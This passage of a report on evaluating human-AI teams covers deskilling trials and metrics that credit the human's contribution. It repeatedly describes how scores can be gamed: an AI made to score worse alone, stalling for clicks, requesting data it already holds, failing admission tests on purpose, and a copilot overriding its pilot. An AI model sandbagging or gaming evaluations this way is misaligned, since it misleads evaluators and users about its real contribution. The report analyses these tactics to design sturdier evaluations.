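Unlike the Polish doctors, who were already skilled, a beginner may fail to gain a skill. This is harder to notice than losing one because the beginner's test scores needn't go down. In the model above, a trainee who starts at 20 and delegates two thirds of the work stays at 20, so tests before and after would show no harm. The same trainee would have reached about 27 after a year of doing the work alone, so the evaluator needs a comparison group that practised without the AI.

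The best-known experiment with such a group was in school mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarises this 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Some practised without AI, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a version of it that gave hints instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI. The table compares the two AI groups with the students who practised without AI.

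| | Scores in practice | Scores in the unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

A team score taken during practice would have put the ordinary chatbot well ahead of no AI, although those students learned the least. It would also have overstated the benefit of the tutoring version, which more than doubled practice scores but left students about as good at mathematics as if they had never had the AI. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) stresses in its reading of the trial that the tutoring version's hints reduced the harm but didn't improve unaided work.

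Adults learning on the job can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had to write two features using a programming library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code for them. A few minutes later, everyone took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which published the study, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes.

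Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant. Four engineers who let it write everything finished fastest, in under 20 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as high as the people without AI. A score for working code per hour would have put the first four on top. However, these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may be people who learn more anyway. The quiz also came within minutes, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later.

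Some other evidence covers longer periods or different tasks. Fan describes a trial with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but worsened their later results without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

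Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help. They randomly varied the cost of asking for help, and people asked more often when it was low. Once the AI was gone, people who had asked for help did worse than those who hadn't, and their scores with the AI had overstated how well they would do alone. Because people chose whether to ask, the comparison between these two groups is only observational.

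Creative work may follow a similar pattern. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with repeated use of AI, one on coming up with many ideas and one on finding a single right answer. They conclude that AI can improve creativity, but that the form of help matters greatly and can affect what people do later on their own. Kulveit and colleagues describe the paper as arguing for AI that acts as a coach and not as "steroids" or "sneakers". Sneakers make a runner faster only while they are on, steroids may leave the runner worse off, and a coach makes the runner faster in a way that lasts. All three could produce the same time in a single race, so a single-session score could miss these differences.

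### When AI help improves later work

The clearest result in the other direction comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed AI in half the sessions and banned it in the other half, with supervisors in the room. The students then took tests without AI.

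Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and the students allowed AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching and a smaller share writing. About 9% of the users mainly had the AI write for them. Those students handed in better essays than the control group in the first session but lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. A score based on the first essay would have missed this loss. But as with the engineers, students chose how to use the AI, and the immediate test had only five questions.

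Time may explain why an ordinary chatbot helped these students when one had harmed the students in the mathematics trial. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same session length, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time learning. Outside a supervised room, students can use the AI to finish sooner. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million learning interactions on ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where at least two of the researchers work. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 26.9%. The researchers compared these with graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot.

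According to Fan's summary of the ALEKS data, results also fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones. This is the pattern in the assessor's table on a large scale, since anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would think students were improving. But the data are observational, and other things also changed in schools over those years.

AI built for teaching has often done well. In a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues, described in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, found that an AI tutor helped students correct their misconceptions as well as human tutors did. Both trials measured the effect almost immediately, and the researchers who ran the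 British trial say a proper test would follow students for months.

There is less evidence from workplaces, and it is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. A law firm that introduced the assistant to build its junior lawyers' skills might therefore improve only those of its senior lawyers.

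Across these studies, people seem to learn more when they do the hard part of the thinking than when the AI does it. Fan considers this a strong hypothesis but not an established fact. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI, but none of the studies Fan reviews randomly assigned how much thinking people did themselves.

### Skills that aren't worth keeping

People have let many skills go without regret. Few accountants can do long division in their heads as quickly as their predecessors, but few people think calculators have made accounting worse. If the assessor's AI is reliable, the insurer may not care that the assessor's own score has fallen from 60 to 50. The Science Media Centre, a British service that collects expert comments for journalists, published a blunter version of this objection to the Polish study: "who cares if more cancer is identified".

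That condition wasn't clearly met in Poland, where detection with the AI was, if anything, lower than unaided detection had been before the AI was introduced. But the objection is sound where a tool does improve results, so it helps to ask what the person will still need the skill for.

People might need their own skill during an outage. If an insurer's AI is unavailable on 1% of days, an assessor who scores 50 instead of 60 on those days lowers their average for the year by only a tenth of a point. That wouldn't justify much practice without the AI. More practice would be justified in an emergency department, where one bad day can kill people and nobody can postpone the work.

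Assessors might also need their own skill to catch the AI's errors, which occur every day. Suppose the AI is wrong on ten claims in a hundred, and the assessor checks every claim properly, always notices these errors, and solves those claims as often as any others. If the assessor's own score fell from 60 to 50, the team's score would drop by one point, ten times the loss from outages. An assessor who approves everything loses nothing by this measure, because they weren't using the skill. But the insurer would then find it harder to bring back real checking if the AI got worse. The experts made a similar point in reply to the blunt version of the objection, saying that a biased AI left unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

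Calculators are different because they almost never make mistakes and anyone can borrow another one. But an accountant still needs enough feel for numbers to notice when someone has typed an extra zero. The skill worth keeping is often narrower than the one people used to have. Anthropic, for example, thinks programmers can safely forget exact syntax but still need to know how to read code and work out why it fails.

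### Testing people without the AI

The simplest remedy is to test people without the AI before they start using it and again later. Kulveit and colleagues include such a test in their proposed benchmark. The evaluator can then split the current uplift into two parts, where H₀ is the person's unaided score at the start and Hₜ is their score now:

T − Hₜ = (T − H₀) + (H₀ − Hₜ).

The first part is the team's gain over what the person could originally do, and the second is the skill the person has lost since. The assessor's uplift of 40 splits into a gain of 30 and a loss of skill of 10. In the Polish clinics, detection with AI was 3.1 points below the original unaided rate, but unaided detection had fallen by 6.0 points, so the whole apparent uplift of 2.9 points came from that fall.

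The original score becomes a worse guide over time because people also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, during which the inexperienced doctors would probably have improved anyway. A comparison group that works without the AI would solve this, but people may refuse to join it, as some developers did in METR's follow-up study. Those who refuse may be the ones who have come to depend on AI most.

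The tests also have to be large enough. If a person has an even chance on each of 100 questions, luck will typically move their score by about five points, and the difference between two tests by about seven. A ten-point fall in one assessor's score could therefore be chance. Averaged over 25 assessors, the typical error in that difference shrinks to about 1.4 points, so a ten-point fall would be easy to detect. Each test needs new questions, because people remember old ones.

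Regular sessions without the AI would both measure skill and preserve some of it. The Polish study was possible only because the clinics switched their AI off on some days. Ordinary working days like these also reveal lapses in attention, which people may hide in a formal exam by trying harder than usual. In the model, an assessor who works without the AI one day in five ends the year at 52 instead of 50. But on those days the team scores 60 or less instead of 90, which lowers its average for the year by at least six points. A manager who is judged on T will want to cancel those days. A short test every few months lowers the average much less, but it does little to prevent the loss of skill it detects.

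How long to wait before the last test depends on what the skill is for. The students in the carbon-capture experiment kept about half of their lead after a week, and nobody knows how much they kept after a year. Developers of general chatbots would struggle to find out. They have records of millions of conversations, but Fan found no study that links such records to the same people's later unaided work on any meaningful scale. Schools, hospitals and professional bodies already test people without help, so with consent they could supply those results.

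## Which formulas credit the human's contribution, and how can each be gamed?

Testing people without the AI shows whether they keep their skill, but not whether they contributed to the team's work. Several formulas are meant to measure that contribution, and most give no credit to a person who approves everything. But a developer can raise the score on each one without giving the person a larger part in the work, often by making the AI do worse on its own or ask for help it doesn't need.

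### Three systems compared

Suppose people who score 60 on a 100-question test without AI take it with one of three assistants, X, Y or Z. People using X approve all its answers, while people using Y correct three of its ten mistakes. Teams using Z score as well as teams using X, but Z gets only 70 questions right when a tester runs it alone.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 60 | 60 | 60 |
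| A | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| T | 90 | 93 | 90 |
| Uplift (T − H) | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| T − A | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Synergy | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Person's Shapley share | 30 | 31.5 | 40 |

T and uplift rank Y first, which suits a buyer who only wants right answers, but they give X and Z the same score. The other three measures subtract A, and all rank Z far above Y, even though Z's users get three more questions wrong than Y's.

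Z may deserve this credit. If it needs facts that only its users know to answer 20 of the questions, those users contribute more than Y's do. But Z could also be X, modified to score worse alone. Suppose the developer makes X pause on 20 questions until the user clicks "continue". Nobody clicks in the solo test, so X leaves those questions blank and A drops to 70. T − A rises from 0 to 20, even though the user contributes only 20 clicks.

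If the team's score (T) stays the same, each point that a developer takes off the AI's solo score (A) adds a point to T − A. Synergy subtracts the larger of A and the human's solo score (H), so it rises just as fast until A falls below H, and then stops rising.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, a model of ordinary benchmarks by Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), suggests how strongly a lab would be tempted to lower A. In the model's simplest version, a lab puts effort into each activity in proportion to the score it gains, divided by how fast the cost rises. Suppose a unit of work on either improving teamwork or lowering A adds one point to T − A, but the cost of improving teamwork rises ten times as fast. The lab would then put ten times as much effort into lowering A.

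Many researchers test only whether a team beats both of its members, which they call complementarity. This yes-or-no test would give Y and Z the same result, and it doesn't measure how large the gain is or how much work it took. Ferrario and colleagues point out that even unskilled people with a very inaccurate AI can pass it, as long as they do less badly together than either does alone.

An evaluator could use one baseline for every system, such as the best score that any AI gets alone. With a baseline of 90, Z's T − A falls to zero. However, subtracting the same number from every team's score ranks the teams in the same order as T does, so it has the same weaknesses.

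### Credit for what the person could have done

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a group's winnings among its members. It adds the members one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each of them adds on arrival. A team of two has only two orders. A person who comes first raises the score from 0 to H, and a person who joins the AI raises it from A to T. The person's share is therefore

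½[H + (T − A)].

The AI's share is ½[A + (T − H)], and the two add up to T.

With X, the person's share is ½[60 + 0] = 30, a third of the credit for work they only approved. Shapley designed the formula to reward members partly for what they could have achieved without the others. That makes it a poor measure of what the person did in the session, though it may be a fair way to pay someone who was ready to do the job alone.

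The person's share of 30 also depends on giving an empty team a score of 0. Guessing on a true-or-false test gets about 50 questions right. If the empty team is given that score instead, a person who scores 60 alone adds only 10, and their share in X's team drops to 5.

Unlike uplift, the Shapley share falls when a person loses skill. If H falls from 60 to 50, the person's share in X's team falls from 30 to 25. But if developers can bring their own people, they have another way to game the measure, which is to choose experts. Replacing a person whose H is 60 with an expert whose H is 80 raises the person's share from 30 to 40, even if the expert also approves everything.

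### The value of another minute

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's scheme includes ∂f/∂L, the change in the team's score per extra minute of human time. People who approve answers without reading them add nothing however long they take, so their ∂f/∂L is zero. The measure can also help a manager decide when to give a reviewer other work, for example if the reviewer's second ten minutes add nothing.

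The result depends heavily on when the evaluator measures it. Suppose Y's team scores 90 + 3(1 − e^(−L/5)) after L minutes. The first minute adds about half a point, and the thirty-first adds about a thousandth. A developer who can influence the time limit would therefore ask for a short one.

The marginal values from the first minute to the last add up to f(K, L) − f(K, 0), which is T − A. A developer who inflates T − A therefore inflates the average value of a minute too. The easiest way is probably to ask people for facts the system already has. For example, a travel assistant with the user's passport number on file could leave the booking form blank until the user types the number in. That minute of typing then seems extremely valuable because the booking depends on it, even though it gives the system no new information.

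### Replacing the person with someone who always accepts

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a related idea for teams of artificial agents, now known as difference rewards. Each agent's reward is the team's score minus what the team would have scored if a fixed default had replaced that agent. For a person working with an AI, the natural default is someone who accepts everything:

D = T − T(always accept).

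D is 0 for X and 3 for Y. D also detects the handicapped version of Z. The stand-in that always accepts would click "continue" whenever the AI paused, so the team would still score 90 and D would be 0, even though T − A is 20.

But the passport trick still works, because the stand-in answers "yes", which isn't a passport number, so the booking fails. A developer could also make the AI give absurd answers to ten easy questions. If the user corrects all ten, T doesn't change, but the stand-in's team loses ten points, so D rises by ten.

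Difference rewards are easy to game in this way when the reward goes to someone other than the agent being replaced. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, the default replaces the same agent that receives the reward. Nothing that agent does affects the subtracted term, so it can raise D only by raising T. The same would be true of a person who received a bonus based on D. But if the bonus goes to the developer, the AI's behaviour affects both terms, so the AI can raise D either by making the real person do better or by making the stand-in do worse.

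### Did the person follow the right advice?

Measures of "appropriate reliance" look at individual decisions instead of total scores. People answer a question alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person ended up with the right answer.
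- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who accepts everything the AI suggests has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores the AI has the reverse. The two rates therefore show whether people tend to rely on the AI too much or too little, which T alone can't show.

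They don't show how often each kind of case comes up, though, and that frequency can reverse the result. The table gives the rates for two of the medical tasks above, calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report.

| | Bleeding risk in the gut | Severity of colitis |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 37% | 34% |
| RSR | 85% | 78% |
| Cases where only the AI was right at first | 1,025 | 519 |
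| Cases where only the clinician was right at first | 485 | 635 |
| T compared with the better of H and A | 78% vs 83% | 84% vs 83% |

The clinicians judging bleeding risk did better on both rates than those judging colitis, but their team performed worse than the AI alone. The colitis team outperformed both the clinicians and the AI. When the clinicians and the AI disagreed about bleeding risk, the AI was usually right, so the clinicians' reluctance to switch lowered their team's performance more. Campagner and colleagues conclude that appropriate reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for synergy.

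A change to the AI can also improve one rate at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A developer who published only RAIR could present the examples as an improvement.

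Combining everything into one appropriate-reliance score doesn't solve the problem either, because when an AI is usually right, the score can rise just because people follow it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score of this kind by 2.1 points for one kind of advice and 3.8 for another, but the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

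A better combination is RAIR + RSR − 100%. It is zero for people who always accept the AI's answer, never accept it or decide by coin toss, so persuasion alone can't raise it. But a developer can still raise it by adding easy questions that the AI gets obviously wrong. Suppose the AI makes ten subtle mistakes, and the person's first answer was right on five of those questions but they kept it only once. Their RSR is 20%. If the AI also gives absurd answers to 20 easy questions, and the person keeps their own right answer every time, RSR rises to 21 out of 25, or 84%. T doesn't change, and the person still misses just as many of the subtle mistakes.

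The interface can inflate RAIR too. If it requires a first answer within five seconds, people will get many questions wrong that they could have solved in a minute. They then correct these answers when they see the AI's, and each correction counts as good reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they tell good advice from bad. The persuasion example above shows why this helps. The AI was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a person who accepted 60% of its answers, whether or not they were right, got 776 cases right. If the 600 answers they accepted had all been right, they would have got 830. If they had accepted all 900 right answers and none of the wrong ones, they would have got 950. So the person lost 54 cases by choosing badly and another 120 by accepting too few answers.

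With the persuasive AI, the same person accepts all 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. The calculated loss from choosing badly falls to zero, because the person no longer makes any choices. A developer scored only on how well people choose would have a reason to stop them from choosing.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to define appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, reports that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. The review finds only limited research on how valid the main approaches are in different fields, so a developer can choose whichever makes its product look best.

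### Keeping the person's options open

A measure can also ignore right answers altogether and ask how much the person's actions affect what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's "empowerment", which they define as

E(s) = max I(actions; resulting state | s).

Here *s* is the current situation and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about the result from the person's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If they can reliably bring about any of eight results, empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If their only options are "approve" and "reject" and both lead to the same result, it is zero.

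This definition catches the wedding-speech assistant that asks for the user's preferences and then ignores them. It also doesn't require an answer key, a solo score for the AI or a guess at what the user wants.

Du and colleagues added empowerment, multiplied by a weight *c*, to the ordinary reward for an AI copilot. The copilot helped 20 people land a simulated spacecraft. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they used the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random continuations instead. People landed successfully about 33% of the time with this copilot, and 17% of the time with one trained without empowerment in its reward.

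When the researchers set *c* too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, so the measure stays high even though the pilot never gets to land. This is a Goodhart failure in a working system, involving a measure meant to protect the pilot's control.

An assistant can also raise empowerment by adding options that nobody cares about. Offering 64 colour schemes for a printed wedding speech gives the user 6 bits of influence, while asking whether to mention the groom's late father gives only 1. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the standard definition of empowerment partly for ignoring the limits of human reasoning and whether people achieve their goals. Most users couldn't compare 64 colour schemes, but the formula counts all of them as usable options.

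Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They cut off human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to fill in routine code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

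In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a standard one 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. These results suggest that the assistant is convenient, but acceptance is a weak test of empowerment, since an assistant that suggested only closing brackets would do very well on it. Predictable code can also contain important decisions. If most programmers store passwords insecurely, the insecure version is the predictable one, and the assistant will write it without stopping.

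Giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on small grids with movable boxes. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal did so more often, in 49% to 96% of layouts.

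Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective increased that empowerment in about half of the affected layouts, but the user then reached fewer goals. In an office, an AI assistant could likewise give a manager more freedom by reserving every meeting room, which would leave the rest of the team with less.

### Same scores, different contributions

The formulas in the first table use only H, A and T, and there is a general argument that no such formula can always be right. Suppose clinics in Leeds and York each use an AI to choose medicines. At both clinics, the doctors alone get 60 of 100 cases right, the AI alone gets 90, and the doctors and AI together get 93. At both, the three extra correct cases come from a doctor telling the AI about a patient's allergy.

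In Leeds, only the doctor knows about these allergies, from talking to the patients. In York, the AI already has them on file, but its developer made it wait for a doctor to type them in. So only the Leeds clinic needs its doctor to supply them. Both clinics have the same H, A and T, so a formula that uses only those three numbers must give both doctors the same credit.

The argument holds however complicated the formula is, so any objection has to be to the example. The most obvious one, which is correct, is that the tester in York measured A unfairly: if the AI had been free to use its own files, it would have scored 93 alone, and T − A would have been zero. But the tester would have to know what was in the files, and H, A and T don't contain that information.

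Even with a fair A, different behaviour can produce the same scores. In the 60-90-90 example at the start, the person may have approved every answer, or may have corrected six wrong answers and changed six right ones to wrong. The difference matters to a hospital that wants its doctors to catch errors.

The argument shows only that no formula is right in every case. T − A may still be a reasonable guide to the person's contribution if few assistants hide what they know. But once developers compete on T − A, they have a reason to build more assistants like the one in York.

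To tell such teams apart, an evaluator needs more information, such as a record of the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer in each case. Each answer can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. H, A and T are each a sum of the shares of cases in some of these combinations, and all eight shares add up to 1. That gives four equations for eight unknowns, so many different patterns fit the same three scores. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, two of the shares are zero, but four equations are still too few to determine the other six.

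Records of this kind would distinguish the person who approved everything from the one who corrected six answers and spoiled six. They wouldn't distinguish Leeds from York, because the same answers change in the same way in both. The always-accepting stand-in wouldn't help either, because it gives neither AI any information about allergies. To tell the two apart, the evaluator would have to run the cases again without the doctor and let each AI use everything it has on file. Only the AI in York would then get the three extra cases right.

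### How much could the person have added?

A low T − A may mean that the person did little, or that there was little they could do. Two mathematical results help explain how these two cases differ.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider yes-or-no questions where each member states a probability. The members are calibrated, so when one of them says 90%, the answer is yes 90% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a decision. This original example shows how a sensible rule can fail:

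| Number of scans | Doctor's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Diseased |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Healthy |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | Healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Diseased |

Both members are calibrated, and each alone would be right on 30 of the 35 scans. If the hospital follows whichever member is more confident, or averages their probabilities, it gets all six disagreements wrong and is right on only 27.

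Peng and colleagues prove that any rule of this kind will do worse than both members in some settings, unless it always follows the same member except when the other is completely certain. They suggest using the exception for certainty by letting one member decide and the other override only obvious errors. But in the theorem, a member who is certain is never wrong, which isn't true of real doctors.

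The theorem doesn't rule out synergy. In the example, a hospital with records of both members' past answers would see that the less confident member is right whenever they disagree, and it would get 33 scans right by following that member. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees need this kind of joint data, which H and A don't provide.

The second result concerns how much the members' errors overlap. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo and colleagues write the share of cases where both members are wrong as

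e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With H at 60% and A at 90%, this comes to 0.04 + 0.147ρ. A team that always chose the right answer when either member had it would therefore score 0.96 − 0.147ρ. That gives the 96% from the opening example if the errors are unrelated, but 93% if ρ is 0.2, and 90% if ρ is about 0.41, the highest value possible with these scores.

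Y's team scored 93. If the errors were unrelated, the team achieved half of the possible gain over the AI, and if ρ was 0.2, it achieved the full gain. T − A is 3 in both cases. If the person knows none of the answers that the AI gets wrong, even a perfect choice between their answers can't raise T − A above zero. A developer who is scored on T − A for such a task can do little to raise the score except lower A.

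Guo and colleagues also tested their theory on about 4,000 human-AI pairs that labelled images. When the correlation was below the threshold they calculated, combining the two answers beat the better member by 4.2 points on average. When it was above the threshold, the gain was 0.3 points, which could be chance. But an evaluator can't easily calculate the threshold for a strong AI, because Guo and colleagues' simple formula is exact only for members whose accuracy is close to that of guessing.

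Teams can also exceed these limits by finding answers that neither member had at first. In the study of colon growths, clinicians made the right final diagnosis in 245 of the 1,371 cases where they and the AI were both wrong at first.

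## Which test designs make approval without checking cost points?

If an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and a person would catch half of its errors, approving everything lowers the team's score by only half a point, which is hard to detect whatever formula an evaluator uses. The evaluator can increase this loss by planting errors, choosing tasks that the AI fails, or giving the person facts that the AI lacks. But a developer can often regain those points without getting people to check more carefully.

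### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues call a case with a planted error a sentinel task. For each case, with probability ρ, the employer replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one. The employer already knows the right answers to these cases and pays the person a bonus *b* for each one they get right. The person doesn't know which cases contain planted errors.

Spot checks work less well than planted errors. When an employer checks a random sample of answers, the AI got most of them right, so a person who approved them unread usually passes. A person who approves a planted error always loses the bonus.

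The person puts in effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it earns:

ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e).

Here μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the person, and q and c are the chance of catching an error and the cost of effort, as before. With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this becomes

e = ρ·μ(b).

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the employer plants errors in 5% of cases and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught. A person who values every extra dollar equally then chooses effort of 0.5, whether the AI errs on one case in five or one in 10,000. They catch half of the planted errors, so the bonuses average 0.25 per case. With an AI that errs on 1% of cases, getting the same effort through a fixed reward for each right answer would cost almost 50 per case. The employer also has to pay for preparing the planted errors and for the time people spend on cases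 whose answers it already knows.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real data from an opinion survey and a protein study, but with simulated workers. It matched the precision of standard methods for about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the protein data. The simulated workers chose their effort by the formula above, so these savings may not carry over to real people.

The scheme also works only if people cannot recognise planted errors without checking. Suppose half the planted errors are so clumsy that people notice them at once. Only about 2.6% of the remaining cases then contain a planted error, so effort on those cases drops from 0.5 to about 0.26. People catch all the clumsy errors and 26% of the other planted ones, so the catch rate the employer records rises from 50% to 63%, even though the catch rate for the AI's real errors falls from 50% to 26%. If people could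 recognise every planted error, they would have no reason to check anything else.

To make planted errors harder to recognise, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made and someone corrected. This requires a stock of such mistakes, and mistakes from an old version of the AI may stand out once the developer releases a new one. The employer can also plant errors by altering the AI's answers, which is easier on a large scale. It is fine if these errors are easier to correct than real mistakes, as long as people have to read just as carefully to find them.

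The scheme can still work if the disguise is imperfect. In one simulation, workers underestimated by 20% the chance that an ordinary case contained a planted error. The scheme did somewhat worse but still beat the standard methods.

The bonus goes to the person, so it gives the AI's developer no reason to make errors easier to find. An evaluator could give the developer a reason by counting the planted cases in the AI's score. In the earlier illustration, when the AI erred on 1% of cases, cutting its error rate by 1% raised the team's score 49 times as much as making its output 1% easier to check. With planted errors in 5% of cases and a bonus of 10, making the output 1% easier to check would instead raise the score about twelve times as much as cutting the error rate by 1%.

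But the developer could get the same credit by making planted errors recognisable. Suppose a financial assistant repeats every figure from its table in a closing summary. If the evaluator alters a figure in the table but forgets to change the summary, the two no longer match. Users may learn to look for mismatches instead of opening the source documents. They would then catch every planted error of this kind but miss the AI's own errors, which appear in both places.

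Planted errors can also do harm, so a hospital that uses them in real work has to withdraw every one the doctor misses before anyone acts on it.

### Tasks that the AI fails alone

Another way to make unchecked approval lose points is to use tasks that the AI almost always gets wrong. Luo and colleagues built *CentaurEval* this way, admitting only task templates that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always failed. In the final set, every model failed every attempt at 42 of the 45 templates.

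This admission test checks only whether the AI fails when working alone. Luo and colleagues also tried to make the tasks slow and tedious to do by hand, but people without AI still passed more than a third of the easy tasks.

The benchmark tests people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. In a fourth condition, a researcher steps in when the AI gets stuck on a strictly defined procedural problem, but gives no help with the task itself. The table shows the share of tasks passed. Claude Sonnet 4 was the AI in both conditions without a human coder.

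| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.89% (12.1 to 28.2) |
| AI alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.67% (0.2 to 1.9) |
| AI with procedural help | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.89% (1.7 to 4.9) |
| People with AI | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.11% (22.5 to 41.3) |

A team that submitted whatever the AI produced on its own would lose about 30 points. The condition with procedural help also partly protects against an assistant that stalls until someone clicks "continue". If the researcher is allowed to clear the stall, the assistant's solo score recovers and the developer gains nothing from the stalling. In this study, procedural help added only about two points, so most of the team's advantage came from something else.

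People made only 90 attempts in each condition, and passed 17 alone and 28 with AI. On the hard tasks, they passed two of 30 alone and seven of 30 with AI. The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for each level of difficulty are much less certain.

Passing such a task shows that the person contributed something, but not what they contributed. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested, such as a new core algorithm. In those cases, the AI may have supplied the main idea, while the person worked out what the task required or noticed that the code was wrong.

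The AI's low score is largely a result of the admission rules, because Luo and colleagues chose the tasks using models that were among the five they then tested. All five date from July 2025 or earlier. The study left out GPT-5 and o3 because its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, didn't support them in the required mode. It is unclear whether newer models can solve these tasks alone. Luo and colleagues accept that some tasks will no longer require a person as models improve.

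If a new model passed 25% of the tasks alone and the team's score stayed at 31%, the team would lose only six points by approving everything. An evaluator would therefore have to repeat the admission test with each new model and remove the tasks it solves. A developer could make its model fail the admission test on purpose, so that tasks its users find easy stay in the benchmark. Using models from several companies makes this harder, because a template is rejected if any one model solves too many of its tasks.

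Developers could also train on the 450 fixed tasks that Luo and colleagues prepared for testing models. The coders worked on new versions generated from the same 45 templates, so a model that had learned the templates might solve the new versions without much human help.

### Facts that only the person has

An evaluator can also make the person necessary by giving them information the AI doesn't have. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time when it has all the facts. The evaluator removes a decisive fact from each of 20 cases out of 100 and gives it only to the person. If the AI now gets half of those 20 cases right, the team scores about 89 when the person approves everything and 99 when the person passes on the missing facts.

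A test that gives people facts the AI lacks is realistic if the AI would also lack them at work. A doctor who has examined a patient often knows things that aren't in the file, and an editor may have heard on the phone what a client really wants. The test is contrived if the evaluator hides a document that the AI would normally be able to read. People might do very well on such a test, but their contribution would disappear once the AI was in use and could read the document. The evaluator should let the AI use everything it can access at work, such as the allergy records at the York clinic.

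Even when the facts really are private, passing them on requires little judgement. A person could paste the whole sheet into the chat, approve whatever comes back and score 99. This design therefore penalises people who approve without sharing what they know, but not people who share everything and then approve without checking.

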